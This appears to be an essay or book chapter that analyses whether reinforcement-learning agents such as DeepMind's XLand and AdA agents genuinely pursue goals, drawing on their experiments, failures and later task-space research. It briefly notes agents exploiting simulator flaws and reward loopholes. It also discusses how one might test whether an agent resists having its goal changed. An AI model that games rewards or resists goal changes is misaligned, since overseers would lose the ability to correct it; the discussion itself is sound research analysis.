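According to DeepMind, by the end of training each fifth-generation agent had gone through 200 billion steps, which would take about 850 years at normal speed. It had played 3.4 million tasks, made from about 700,000 games and 4,000 worlds. Those games are a tiny fraction of the space, which contains more than 10³⁷ two-player games, so an agent that only looked up stored games would have failed the test. An agent that had learned to carry any named object to any named place, and to keep any named player in sight, would have done very well, whether we call that a procedure or a large, well-organised repertoire.

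The 42 hand-made tasks are better evidence, because many of them could hardly ever arise in training. The final agent earned reward on 36 of them. Across all 42, it averaged 585 rewarded steps out of 900, which is at least 65% of the best possible score.

In one of these tasks, a sphere starts at the top of a slope, and the agent earns reward while the sphere is neither touching the bottom floor nor in the agent's grip. The fourth-generation agent met this goal only briefly at a time, by repeatedly lifting the sphere and dropping it, which earned reward while it fell. The fifth-generation agent met the goal for longer by throwing the sphere up the slope and blocking its way down, often pinning it against a wall and then standing still for the rest of the episode.

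### A ramp and a row of cubes

In the best-known episode, the agent has to get near a purple pyramid on an upper floor that no ramp reaches. It had never faced this in training, where the worlds always had a way up. The task resembles the imaginary test in which a ball sits on a ledge and a plank lies nearby.

The agent first moves around the block as if looking for a ramp. Then it starts throwing objects around. After about five seconds, a slab happens to land with one end resting on the upper floor, and the agent uses its freeze gadget to fix it there. A moment later the pyramid comes into view with the slab leading up to it, and the agent walks up.

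Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or that it may have learned to move objects around whenever it doesn't know what to do. Neither explanation involves a plan to build a ramp. The agent had also climbed ramps throughout training, so walking up the slab was nothing new. The freezing is the interesting step because the agent froze the right object at the right moment, but we can't tell from a single episode whether it was saving a useful slab or often freezes things it has just thrown.

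DeepMind shows the same agents reaching the pyramid in several other ways, so this wasn't a one-time fluke, but neither account gives a success rate. The agent never scored on another hand-made task that also requires using objects to reach a higher floor.

The cube puzzle takes longer. Three cubes lie in an open room, and the goal is to have the black and yellow cubes each near the purple one but not near each other. The solution is a row with the purple cube in the middle. The agent begins by pushing all three together, which leaves the black and yellow cubes too close to each other. About ten seconds in, it turns to look at the cubes, then starts moving them again. It keeps looking and rearranging until around 50 seconds, when it hits on an arrangement that works, looks at it, and leaves the cubes alone.

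The agent had received no signal that it had succeeded, so its stopping at that point is impressive. Its search looks much less impressive. A person who understood the three conditions would see the answer in a few seconds, while the agent seems to have shuffled the cubes until they happened to satisfy the goal.

### Playing against its earlier selves

To see how behaviour towards other players developed, the researchers saved 13 copies of the final-generation agent, one every 10 billion steps, and played every copy against every other and against itself. They ran 1,000 episodes for each of the 169 pairings. The copies had never trained against one another.

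Later copies of the agent were better at both hiding and seeking in hide-and-seek, which wasn't among the training games. An arms race between hiders and seekers therefore can't explain the improvement, although it could for OpenAI's players. But the agents had played many games in which one player had to see another who was busy with something else, so they had in effect practised seeking.

A second probe tested how agents handle conflict. One player could bring either a purple or a yellow sphere to the orange floor, and the other needed the yellow sphere on the grey floor. Both spheres were equally far away. When copies from later in training were paired with themselves, the first player more often chose the purple sphere and left the yellow one for the other, although this didn't clearly increase their reward. Stooke and colleagues interpret this as a learned tendency to avoid conflict.

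The peaceful behaviour could have a simpler explanation. All the episodes took place in a single world, with the same colours in the same places, so an agent that preferred purple spheres, or the side of the room where the purple one was, would have looked just as peaceful. Swapping the colours and positions would have distinguished the two explanations.

The third game was a version of Chicken, in which each player can give way or try to dominate. In theory, a player who dominates one who gives way gets 2, and a player who gives way gets 1, but if both try to dominate, both get 0. Later copies gave way more often when they played against themselves, and dominated more often against earlier copies. The researchers suggest that cooperation only works if both sides are capable of it.

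But XLand's version of Chicken differs from the standard game. It represents the payoff of 2 by giving the dominating player two options it can satisfy, while a player that gives way has only one. Under the reward rule above, satisfying both options still earns a reward of 1 per step. Dominating therefore offered more ways to earn the same reward, so an agent that gave way sacrificed very little. This makes it hard to interpret the result as a growing preference for cooperation.

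Some of the agent's behaviour towards others looks habitual. In a game modelled on rock-paper-scissors, each player earns reward for holding a coloured sphere unless the opponent holds the same colour or the one that beats it. Against an opponent that always went for yellow, the final agent could have earned reward every time by holding purple, without competing for a sphere. Instead, it took the yellow sphere from the opponent and fended off attempts to get it back. Stooke and colleagues also report that their agents tag any player who holds an object relevant to the agent's own goal, whatever that player intends to do with it. This rule would help in most competitive games, and an agent can follow it without considering what the opponent wants.

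### Where the agent fails

The six hand-made tasks on which the final agent never scored are at least as informative as the successes.

| Failed task | What it requires | Nearest task on which the agent scored |
|---|---|---|
| Wide gap | Cross a gap in the floor to reach an object | The same with a narrower gap |
| Climb | Use objects to reach the target on a higher floor | The improvised ramp |
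| Cube with teaser | Reach a cube that is in view but has no direct path to it | Finding a cube without the tempting view; reaching a floor despite such a view |
| Leading a follower (two versions) | Bring a co-player that follows the agent to a particular floor | None |
| Herding | Make another player stand near certain objects | None |

In the wide-gap task, the agent falls into the chasm and can't get out. The training worlds contained no inescapable places. The researchers suggest that the agents "assume that they cannot get trapped", but a simpler description is that the worst result of a fall in training was having to walk back. The failure is only weak evidence against the idea that the agent was pursuing the object, since a person trying to cross a frozen lake could also fall in if they had never heard of thin ice.

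Tasks that need several ramps are better evidence of whether the agent understands what a ramp is for. If it had understood this when it built the first ramp, it should have been able to build a second in the same way. If the first ramp was largely luck, the agent would have to get lucky several times in a row. Suppose, for illustration, that throwing objects around produces a usable ramp in one episode out of five. The agent would then get three ramps in fewer than one episode in a hundred.

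Of the XLand tasks, the cube with a teaser comes closest to testing whether the agent follows a habit or pursues an outcome, because the agent has to turn away from a target it can see. The agent could find a cube in a complex world without such a view, so its trouble with the teaser is what we'd expect from a habit of heading for the target as soon as it appears. But the agent did reach a target floor in a world with a similar trap, and each version is a single hand-made task, so the layout could explain the difference.

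Leading a follower is the most revealing failure. The co-player's whole policy is to stay close to the agent, so walking to the right floor and waiting would do it. But the agent can't see the co-player's goal. It would have to find out by trying something and watching how the other player responds, and Stooke and colleagues note that it doesn't do this. It had probably had next to no practice at it either, because the task filter discards tasks on which the agent never scores, and moving an unwilling co-player to a given floor is just such a task. (Half an hour of further training on the easier version was enough to fix the problem.)

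### Is experimentation a way of pursuing goals?

The *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest whose author worked at DeepMind, headlined its issue on XLand "agents that know how to experiment". The word "experiment" suggests that the agents have a question, pick a test that might answer it, and use the result to choose the next test. Stooke and colleagues more cautiously describe the behaviour as a possible fallback, something the agent does with objects when it can't see directly how to satisfy its goal.

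The evidence fits the fallback better. The agent experiments with cubes and slabs but not with other players, even when a player is the only thing worth experimenting on. Nobody has shown that it learns from its failed attempts. If it did, it should avoid arrangements it has already tried and solve the puzzle sooner than an agent that shuffles the cubes at random and stops when the goal holds. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether 50 seconds is quick or slow. The puzzle also doesn't show that the agent picks out the relevant objects, because the researchers had removed nearly everything else from the room and the goal mentioned all three remaining cubes.

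The habit is still related to the goal. The agent stops moving the cubes when the relations in its goal description hold, and with a different description it would presumably stop at a different arrangement. It also switches successfully when the description changes halfway through an episode. Shuffling objects and checking them against a goal is crude, but it works for a great many goals, unlike the hide-and-seek players' ramp-locking. The agent therefore looks like a goal-conditioned policy with a rather limited set of methods.

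Self reward-play is a likely source of this behaviour. It rewarded the first two generations for changing things until their goal became true and then changing them again until it became false. Distillation then passed on the teacher's behaviour, but only for steps that followed an unrewarded one. The third generation would thus have inherited the habit of changing things while the goal is unmet, but not the habit of undoing a success. Under the ordinary reward, it would then have learned to leave a success alone. The result would be an agent that moves objects around until its goal holds and then stops, which is what it does in the cube puzzle.

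This is an inference from the training method, and no experiment has confirmed it. When the researchers removed self reward-play, they measured how many tasks the agents scored on, but not whether the agents still experimented. Ordinary reward alone might have produced the same behaviour, since trying things out is a sensible way to pursue a goal you don't know how to reach. Researchers could test this by training a lineage without any self reward-play, bringing it to the same level of skill by other means, and giving it the cubes.

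If the inference is right, the designers more or less directly taught the agents to experiment, by rewarding them for it. The experimentation would then be weaker evidence that open-ended training produces general problem-solving by itself. It would also be a good example of how a reward can affect an agent's behavior generations after the designers have stopped using it.

### How alignment writers read the results

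XLand attracted a lot of attention on AI safety forums. Some saw it as a proof of concept for general, goal-directed agents, and expected that one or two successors with much more computing power would do for agents what GPT-3 had done for text. Others were struck by the agents' trial-and-error strategy of moving things around until something works. They pointed out that this is harder than it sounds, because an agent has to learn to do it with suitable objects, to do it only when it has no better idea, and to stop as soon as it succeeds.

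The sceptics replied that every part of the method was already known and that the approach would be far too expensive outside a toy world. Each step towards realism needs a better simulator, and agents are very good at finding flaws in simulators, as the hide-and-seek agents had shown. The carefully chosen tasks also meant that the agents didn't need real curiosity, which the sceptics thought a more capable system would need.

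They also objected that XLand's goal language can't express what people care about, a point that bears more directly on safety. Its vocabulary is one problem. Another is that XLand's reward depends only on the present state of the world, so a goal can't require "first the ball, then the cube", or "fetch the ball without having knocked anything over on the way". The "and" and "or" structure isn't really the problem, because any logical combination of statements can take that form if it has enough options.

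An XLand agent is given a new goal in each episode, and nothing in these tests suggests that it also has a goal of its own. Both camps nevertheless tended to talk as if it had the kind of goal that worries people, a settled aim that it would defend. The tests can't exclude such an aim, since in all of them following the description was also the way to get reward. But scaling up an XLand agent might well produce a more capable follower of formal instructions. The sceptics' complaint about the goal language would then be the more pressing safety problem, because the agent would be only as safe as the goals that people managed to write down.

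Meulemans, Lindner and Dorner gave a more practical response in *Proposal*. They suggested looking for scaling laws, which are regular relationships between how complex the problems are and how well agents generalise. They thought reinforcement learning differed from language modelling in how its tasks vary in complexity. Scaling laws would show whether the XLand result was part of a predictable upward trend, which both the people alarmed by it and the sceptics were guessing about.

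### Later task spaces

DeepMind extended XLand into XLand 2.0, where AdA trained. Other groups have since built generated task spaces that need little enough computing power for university researchers to use, which has made it easier to see which parts of the training method matter.

*Kinetix* (2024) applied open-ended training to control problems in simulated physics. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) classes it among environments that are goal-conditioned "in spirit", meaning that the goal could be separated from the rest of the task. It is harder to tell what an agent pursues when the goal and the scene are presented together, because the agent may be responding to the look of the scene rather than to the goal. In XLand the goal is a separate input, so a researcher can change it and leave the scene unchanged.

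*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) showed more clearly why it matters to choose tasks well. Its agents move around small grid worlds with rooms, keys, balls and locked doors, and follow instructions such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square". A small diagram of states, called a reward machine, tracks the agent's progress, so goals can specify the order of events, which XLand's goals could not. When the researchers drew instructions and worlds independently, only 2.7% of the pairs were solvable, because an instruction might, for example, call for a red door in a world without doors. Agents trained on these random pairs solved almost nothing.

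Their method, ATLAS, keeps a store of pairs on which the agent seems to be doing worse than it could, and trains the agent on them. It estimates the shortfall by comparing the agent's expected reward with its best result so far on the same pair. An unsolvable pair never yields a good result, so ATLAS finds no shortfall and drops it. Some versions of ATLAS also alter stored pairs by moving an object or adding a step to the instruction. One version started from single rooms with one object and one-step instructions, and alterations alone were enough to produce complicated problems and strong performance.

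When the researchers limited random sampling to instructions that mentioned only objects present in the world, the share of solvable tasks rose to 83.4%, and random sampling did as well as ATLAS, with a success rate of about 92%. So ATLAS's choice of tasks had helped mainly by avoiding impossible ones. Much of the large effect of XLand's task filter may also have come from avoiding impossible tasks, although the filter also removed tasks that had become too easy.

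Furelos-Blanco and colleagues also tested for irreversible mistakes like the XLand agent's fall into the chasm. In one of their 150 hand-made problems, the agent has to face a square, but unlocking the blue door to reach one of the squares makes the problem unsolvable. Agents trained with ATLAS, whose training problems had included doors that were best left locked, did far better than agents trained on random pairs. Agents seem able to learn to avoid irreversible mistakes if they have had the chance to make some. This supports the view that the XLand agent fell because it lacked experience, not because it didn't care about reaching the object.

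An XLand agent that passes the yellow cube on its way to fetch the purple sphere learns only about fetching the sphere. Matthews and colleagues developed a method, LEO, that learns about every goal from each attempt. They tried it on Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for each episode, and defined 512 goals, from standing next to a tree to making a diamond pickaxe. In each situation, the LEO network estimates the future reward for every combination of a goal and an action. Training can then correct the estimates for all 512 goals after each step, which reduces speed by only 34%. Replaying each attempt separately for every goal would have been 264 times slower than LEO.

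LEO made progress on many hard goals where ordinary goal-conditioned training made almost none, but it was often worse on easy ones. Its network has to spread its capacity over all 512 goals because the goal isn't used until the very end, when the system reads off the relevant row of estimates. The best results came from using LEO as a teacher for an ordinary network that receives its goal from the start. For example, LEO learned a clumsy way to collect a piece of coal early on, which supplied enough successes for the ordinary network to learn a good method that it had never learned alone. LEO's own performance on that goal ended up poor.

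Obeying 512 different commands doesn't show that an agent has a general ability to pursue goals. An agent that uses LEO alone has a fixed list of goals, with a separate set of estimates for each, and adding a 513th would require changing the network. Yet from its behaviour on those 512 commands, we couldn't tell it from an agent that understands what it is told. XLand's goals are harder to cover with a list, because there are more than 10¹⁸ of them and the agent can handle combinations it has never seen. However, a list could easily hold the 212 statements that make up those goals.

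## Adapting within minutes: the AdA agent

The XLand agents had a single attempt at each new game, and they never saw their reward. DeepMind's next agent, AdA (Adaptive Agent), gets several attempts and sees its reward, but it can often discover the rules of its games only by trying things out. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it from scratch on games drawn from a pool of 25 billion. AdA's weights stay fixed during a test, so it has to keep anything it learns about a new game in its memory.

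### Hidden rules and repeated trials

AdA plays in XLand 2.0, which keeps the walled landscapes and coloured objects of the first XLand and adds production rules. When a rule's condition is met, the objects in the condition vanish and new ones appear. For example, bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube might turn the pair into a purple pyramid. A game can show its rules to the player, hide them completely, or hide only an object or a relation. The goals are simpler than in the first XLand, with one relation each, such as "hold a black cube". But if the world contains no black cube, the player has to find out how to make one.

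The task generator starts from a goal and adds a chain of one to four rules that the player must trigger in order. It then adds up to ten distractor objects and some dead-end rules, which turn useful objects into useless ones. Combining the wrong objects can make the game impossible to win until it resets, so an agent that triggered every rule it could would often fail.

Each trial lasts 10 to 40 seconds, after which the objects return to their starting positions, but the rules stay the same and AdA keeps its memory. In training, an episode consists of one to six trials, and AdA loses its memory only when the episode ends. Training increases the discounted reward from the whole episode, so it favours agents that use what they found in early trials to do better in later ones. This is meta-reinforcement learning, in which training on many tasks teaches an agent to adapt to a new one from memory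 alone. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) applied the idea to much smaller problems, such as choosing between options with unknown payouts, and gave its agents their previous action and previous reward as inputs.

AdA also receives both of these inputs, along with a small image, the goal, any visible rules, and the number of trials and seconds left. Because reward is one of its inputs, AdA could in principle learn to pursue a high value of that input, regardless of the goal description.

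AdA's memory is a Transformer, the kind of network that language models use, so it can look up stored moments from its past directly. This memory covers the last 1,800 steps, or four minutes, the length of six of the longest trials. A plain recurrent network, which compresses the past into a summary of fixed size, failed to adapt in these games. Letting the recurrent network look up stored moments as well gave it most of the Transformer's advantage.

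### How the training works

AdA's training also selects its tasks, but by a different measure from the first XLand's. The system keeps an archive of the 1,000 tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the reward AdA gets and the reward a perfect player would get. Nobody knows what a perfect player would get in a randomly generated game, so the system uses AdA's surprise as a stand-in:

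fitness = average of |r_t + γV_{t+1} − V_t| over the steps of the last trial

The quantity between the bars is the δ from hide-and-seek, the amount by which a step turned out better or worse than the network predicted. Only the last trial counts, because an agent that is still learning the rules will often predict badly. If AdA's predictions are still far off in the last trial, it probably has more to learn about games of that kind.

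Four times out of five, the system tests a new task, which replaces the lowest-ranked task in the archive if its fitness is higher. The rest of the time, it trains AdA on a task from the archive. The selected tasks grew more complex as training went on, although the ranking doesn't measure complexity. Agents that trained on uniformly random tasks did much worse.

The learning algorithm, Muesli, trains the network to predict its rewards, values and actions for the current step and the next four. It also shifts the policy towards actions that look better than average:

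target probability of action a ∝ π(a) · exp(clip(A(a)))

π(a) is the current probability of the action and A(a) is its advantage, rescaled to a standard size. Clipping caps the advantage so that one lucky estimate can't change the policy too much. If two actions are equally likely and have advantages of +1 and −1, the targets are about 88% and 12%. Four steps is only half a second of play, so these short predictions can't plan an experiment that will pay off in a later trial. If AdA does plan that far ahead, the planning has to come from its memory and its value estimates.

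For the first 4 billion steps, AdA also learned by distillation from a smaller teacher, which had itself trained from scratch for 25 billion steps. AdA then continued on reward alone, up to 100 billion steps in total. The teacher has 76 million weights, and the single-player AdA has 353 million. Distillation was crucial for large networks. Without a teacher, a network of 533 million weights did worse than one of 76 million, but with a teacher it did clearly better.

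AdA experiments a great deal, even though neither it nor its teacher trained on anything like self reward-play, the altered reward that the early XLand agents received for changing things. Ordinary reward can therefore be enough to produce experimentation, at least when the rules are hidden and the agent gets another try. This weakens the case that the early XLand agents needed self reward-play to experiment. It could still have been the source of their habit, though, because their games had no hidden rules to discover.

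### What AdA does with more trials

Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 generated tasks that were not in its training set. They gave it between 1 and 13 trials per task and scored only the last trial, relative to a copy of AdA that had trained further on the test tasks. More trials improved the score on over 80% of the tasks. The second trial helped most, but AdA kept improving up to 13 trials, even though it had never trained with more than six. Beyond 13, it improved only if its training had included episodes of up to 24 trials.

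In Wrong Pair Disappears, one of the hand-made tasks, AdA has to hold a black cube, but there isn't one at the start. One hidden rule creates the cube from the right pair of objects, and another destroys the ingredients needed to make it. Given one or two trials, AdA tries different combinations and either creates the cube or loses the ingredients. Given more, it collects the right objects and combines them by a shorter route. By the eighth trial, it does nearly as well as the copy with extra training.

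Four tasks called Same Signature are the most useful for judging whether AdA relies on a repertoire. Bauer and colleagues explain on the project's website that all four look identical to AdA at the first step, with the same world, objects, goal and number of hidden rules. In one, AdA has to bring together two objects of matching colour. In another it must trigger three rules, and in a third two of the three rules are dead ends. AdA therefore can't begin by recognising which task it is in and running the matching routine. It could still have a general routine for all of them, such as "try a pair, and repeat whatever led to reward". Such a habit would serve whatever goal AdA has been given, as we'd also expect of a goal-conditioned policy.

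The comparison with people used 30 hand-made tasks and 100 players, who first practised on 23 other tasks. Both AdA and the players improved with more trials, and AdA's median score rose at least as steeply as theirs. "Human timescale" refers to this rate of improvement and is a fair description of the test, but AdA had already practised for 100 billion steps in this kind of world. The absolute scores are harder to compare, because the players reported lag and the controls gave AdA an advantage in some tasks.

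The players could solve a few tasks that AdA couldn't. In Spacer Tool, two objects have to end up close together, but lifting or touching either one destroys it, so the player has to push them with a third object. Situations like this are extremely rare in XLand, and the copy with extra training failed too. AdA failed even after a human expert had played the first trial for it, so it seems to lack the skill rather than just the idea. We can therefore learn little from this failure about what AdA is pursuing.

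Demonstrations did help elsewhere, although AdA had never trained on any. In tasks with one or two rules to trigger, AdA usually triggered the right rule immediately after watching the demonstration. With three or more rules, it tended to remember only some of them and went back to exploring.

### Two players and one goal

A second version of AdA trained on an equal mix of single-player tasks and two-player tasks in which both players had the same goal. Its training partners were earlier versions of itself. In the task Pass Over the Wall Repeatedly, an opaque wall separates the players, who must pass three objects across in a certain order. Two copies of AdA got better at this over successive trials by dividing the work and shortening their routes. They received no reward for cooperation beyond the reward for the shared goal.

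Bauer and colleagues measured the benefit of a partner on the 216 two-player test tasks that one player could solve alone. Two copies of AdA did far better than AdA paired with a player that acted at random. Bauer and colleagues concluded that the copies were dividing the labour, which is plausible given the videos. But a random partner can knock objects away or trigger a dead end, so part of the gap may come from removing that interference. A partner that stood still would have been a better comparison.

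Because the players share a goal, passing the object over the wall also doesn't show what each one is pursuing. A player would have reason to pass the object whether it pursued only its own reward, pursued the pair's reward or simply acted on the goal description.

### Bigger networks, longer memories, more tasks

Larger networks scored higher, and the benefit was greater when AdA had more trials. From 41 to 533 million weights, the relationship between size and score looked roughly like a power law, a pattern also seen in language models. This partly provides the scaling laws that were called for after the first XLand results. But when every network was given the same total amount of computation, one with 141 million weights did best.

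Longer memories also helped, up to 4,200 steps, the longest that Bauer and colleagues tried. Networks trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks outperformed networks of the same size trained on 200 million, and the gap was wider for larger networks. Varied landscapes mattered too. When every task took place in a single empty room, increasing network size beyond about 112 million weights made performance worse.

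These results show that AdA adapts steadily better with scale, but not that larger networks are more goal-directed, because either a better search routine or a stronger tendency to pursue an outcome would raise the score. The effect of the task pool is a little more informative. Large networks have more room to memorise, so it makes sense that they need more tasks before a general method works better than a collection of specialised ones.

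### Is exploration a drive or a means?

An agent can explore without valuing exploration, so AdA's readiness to explore doesn't show that it is curious. Suppose there are two boxes. The safe box gives a reward of 0.6 in every trial. The other box is untried, and it gives either 1 every time or 0 every time, with equal probability.

With one trial, the safe box is better, since it pays 0.6 and the untried one pays 0.5 on average. With three trials, the agent does better by opening the untried box first. Half the time it finds 1, stays with that box and earns 3. The other half it finds 0, goes back to the safe box and earns 1.2. The average is 2.1, against 1.8 for taking the safe box three times. More generally, with n trials the comparison is

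0.5 + 0.8(n − 1) against 0.6n

and exploring wins as soon as there are two trials. An agent that pursued only its total reward would therefore explore, and it would stop exploring when there was no time left to use what it found.

This calculation leaves out discounting. If each trial lasts 300 steps and γ is 0.99, a reward one trial later is worth only about 5% of the same reward now, so the safe box is the better choice no matter how many trials follow.

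Even when exploring is the best policy, an agent may not learn it in training. Exploring only helps if the agent acts on what it learns, and a beginner can't do that reliably. If the agent picks the better box with probability q after opening the untried one, its total over three trials is 1.1 + q, which is more than the safe box's 1.8 only if q is above 0.7. A beginner that chooses at random has a q of 0.5 and gets 1.6, so it learns to stay with the safe box and never practises using what it finds by exploring.

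Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, found this problem in a similar game with 100 choices. One option always paid 0.5, and the others paid 0 on average, though the best of them paid more than 0.5. They trained agents with RL², the standard method that AdA's training builds on. Four of the five training runs produced agents that always took the safe option, for a total of 50. When the safe option paid 0, the same method learned to explore and did well. Norman and Clune's method, which trains one policy to gather information and another to use it, averaged about 128 when the safe option paid 0.5. They point out that their exploring policy doesn't avoid negative rewards, which could be dangerous in a robot cook, for example. This policy is probably the closest example here of an agent that explores for its own sake, and it does so because its designers rewarded it for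 being informative.

Exploration can also appear without any regard for later trials. Rentschler and Roberts (2025), in *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, trained agents to choose between three options whose payouts stayed the same for a while and then changed. The agents explored when the payouts lasted long enough and their memory was large enough. But they went on exploring when training gave them no credit at all for rewards in later episodes. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that the agents' choices are close to random when they have little evidence, and become firmer as evidence builds up. These agents started from a pretrained language model, so they are only indirect evidence about agents trained from scratch. (Contrastive learning towards a single goal can also produce exploration that nobody rewarded.)

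So AdA might explore because it values exploring, because it aims for later reward, or because it hedges when it is unsure. Two of Bauer and colleagues' results help distinguish these explanations. First, when AdA had only one trial, it did as well as an agent trained exclusively on single trials. An agent that valued exploring enough to sacrifice reward for it should have done worse. Second, AdA's first-trial scores were almost identical whether it had one trial in total or eight, although it had access to that number. An agent that explored for the sake of later reward might have accepted a lower score in the first of eight trials.

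So AdA shows no sign of a drive that lowers its reward, or of making the sacrifice that the two boxes call for. Bauer and colleagues say that AdA's behaviour may be the best policy for these tasks, or that the discount and the reward from early trials may have made it short-sighted. Norman and Clune also suspect that AdA would struggle wherever exploring means giving up reward. In most XLand 2.0 games, it rarely does. If an agent has no black cube and doesn't know how to make one, it can only get reward by trying combinations, so a curious agent and a purely reward-seeking one would behave in much the same way.

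A test for exploration for its own sake has to make the information useless for earning reward. Suppose AdA learns from earlier trials that boxes of a certain kind never give a reward above 0.5. In the last trial, it could choose between a safe box that gives 0.6 and an untried box of that kind that gives either 0 or 0.5. An agent that explores for later reward would take the safe box, and so would one that hedges, because the untried box can't be better. If AdA understood the rewards and still regularly opened the untried box, that would be good evidence of a drive to explore. The test has to use an agent that has never trained on this sort of choice, since training would teach it to take the safe box.

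Two of the hand-made tasks come fairly close. In Don't Act, the player earns reward from the start but loses it for the rest of the trial if it lifts or touches either of the two objects. In Don't Peek, looking at an object destroys it. A failure in the first trial could be an accident, or a habit from games that usually require handling objects. An agent that kept touching the objects in later trials, after seeing its reward disappear each time, would be harder to explain as a reward-seeker. But it might just have a stubborn habit, which is why the version with the boxes would be better.

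### When the goal and the reward disagree

During training, AdA received reward exactly when the goal description was satisfied. We could separate the reward from the description by leaving the goal as "hold a black cube" but rewarding AdA for holding a yellow sphere. Both objects would be visible, and AdA would have several trials.

In the first trial, the agent would presumably pick up the cube, because the goal description is its only clue. If it acted only on the description, it would keep picking up the cube in every trial, despite getting no reward. If it pursued the observed reward instead, it would put the cube down, try other things and, after finding the sphere, go straight to it in later trials.

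A mixture seems most likely. AdA needs the goal description to guide its early search, but once it has found something that works, the reward is a much clearer sign of success than a small, blurry image. Training would plausibly produce a network that searches according to the description and then repeats whatever was followed by reward. Even a complete switch to the sphere wouldn't prove that AdA values reward itself, since it could be using the reward as evidence about what the description means.

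Bauer and colleagues report no test of this kind. It would be easy to run, since it requires changing only one input, without further training.

In one navigation task, AdA responded poorly to both signals. The goal is a yellow cube on the right, visible at the start but out of sight by the time the path forks. According to the project's website, AdA tends to go left for several trials in a row and gets no reward. It does better in the same world when the goal is a black cube on the left, so it may have picked up a preference in training either for black cubes or for going left. After one demonstration of the right-hand path, AdA reliably reaches the yellow cube.

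AdA thus had the ability to get there and a description of what to look for, and each failed trial gave it evidence that the left path brought no reward. For a while, it followed its habit anyway. This is much like the imaginary agent that keeps walking to the left-hand wall when the ball is on the right, except that AdA can't see the cube when it chooses. It's only one task, but it shows that an agent can adapt well across hundreds of games and still have particular habits that override its goal.

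### In-context reinforcement learning since AdA

Researchers now usually call AdA's kind of learning "in-context reinforcement learning", because the agent improves by using the record of its own actions and rewards. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) notes that most of this work still uses small models trained from scratch in games or robotics. Several of the larger projects have replaced trial and error in training with imitation, in which the network is given a record of play and learns to produce the action an expert would have taken.

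Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, trained a model called OmniRL in this way on abstract problems made up of numbered states and actions, with random rules and rewards. They found that the model needed at least 10,000 different tasks before it learned how to learn a new one. With fewer, it relied on what they call task recognition. The project's page explains this as memorising the training environments and activating the matching skill, which amounts to a behavioural repertoire.

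The threshold of 10,000 won't carry over directly to XLand, where tasks share most of their physics and objects. But the finding makes it less likely that AdA, with its far larger pool, mainly recognises tasks. Wang and colleagues also found that models that generalise more widely may need longer to adapt, so quick success on a new task can mean that the task wasn't very new. Large collections of tasks are becoming easier to obtain. *XLand-100b*, for example, offers complete learning histories from nearly 30,000 tasks in a simple grid version of XLand.

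In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train a network with 928 million weights on 209 tasks, including robot control, driving and the heating of buildings. Starting with an empty memory, the network improved from episode to episode in most of the domains it had trained on. Its predecessor, *Vintix* (2025), also corrected itself on training tasks but showed only preliminary signs of adapting to variations of them.

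For 46 unseen tasks, Polubarov and colleagues filled the network's memory with up to 2,500 steps of expert play. The network then reached between 78% and 102% of the expert's performance in four of the ten domains. Because the examples show what to do as well as what earns reward, the result doesn't measure how well the network would work out a task without them. The network was also trained entirely by matching an expert's actions, so any apparent pursuit of reward could be copied from the expert.

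*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning but starts from a language model. After training across multiple episodes, the model matched GPT-5.2 in environments it had never seen. The paper argues that many earlier agents generalised poorly because they trained from scratch or on narrow data. If that's right, the agents that adapt most widely will usually have learned from human text first, and it will be harder to tell which of their goals came from reward.

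## Experiments that change the goal or the task after training

To find out what a trained agent is pursuing, researchers can change its instructions, rewards or surroundings and see what it still pursues. DeepMind replaced an XLand agent's goal mid-episode, and OpenAI trained its hide-and-seek agents further on new tasks. Other groups have moved the object an agent seemed to be pursuing, to see whether the agent would follow it.

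### Replacing an XLand agent's goal

During training, an XLand agent's goal never changed within an episode, so the agent could have read its goal once, remembered it and ignored the description from then on without losing any reward.

Stooke and colleagues tested what happens when the goal changes partway through an episode. They took 500 tasks from the test set, each with a goal that consisted of a single relation, and lengthened the episode by half, to 1,350 steps. The agent had one goal for the first 450 steps, then a different goal for the remaining 900, and only those 900 were scored. The other players did nothing throughout. For comparison, they ran the agent with its memory wiped at the switch. The two versions scored almost exactly the same.

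So the agent keeps consulting the description. If pursuing the first goal for a minute had left a lasting aim in its memory, the agent that remembered that minute should have done worse than the one that didn't. We might instead expect it to do slightly better, because it had already seen some of the world. Perhaps it makes little use of what it has seen, or perhaps the benefit hid a small harm to its performance from the old goal. An average over 500 tasks can't distinguish these two explanations.

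The comparison is weaker evidence about aims built into the weights, because both versions share them and any such aim would have affected both equally. The better evidence against a built-in aim is that the agent does well on thousands of different goals, which it couldn't do if it kept abandoning them for a favourite. A weak preference that only matters once the current goal is satisfied could still have gone unnoticed. The goals were also very simple, and an agent halfway through a more complex one, such as arranging three cubes, might have more trouble abandoning it.

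This experiment doesn't test whether the agent would resist a change to its goal. The agent had never experienced a switch in training, so it had no reason to expect one, and it had no way to prevent one. A different agent could want to hold the purple sphere for as long as that was the goal in its description, and block a switch if it expected one. After an unexpected switch, it would still pursue the new goal and score the same as the XLand agent. In a test for this kind of resistance, the agent would need to know about the switch in advance and have some way to stop it, like the lever in the imaginary yard.

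### Changing a driver's priorities

XLand's goal input specifies which states of the world earn reward. A driving policy from Apple also receives numbers that set the penalty for each kind of mistake. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a single network to control every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated city, with up to 150 of them in each world. Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres and used no human driving data. The reward combines progress towards a destination with penalties for mistakes such as collisions, running red lights and braking too hard. Each road user has random weights on these terms and sees its own weights but not the others'.

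After training, a researcher can adjust these reward weights without changing the network. When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues lowered the weight for red lights, the policy became more likely to run them to achieve its other objectives.

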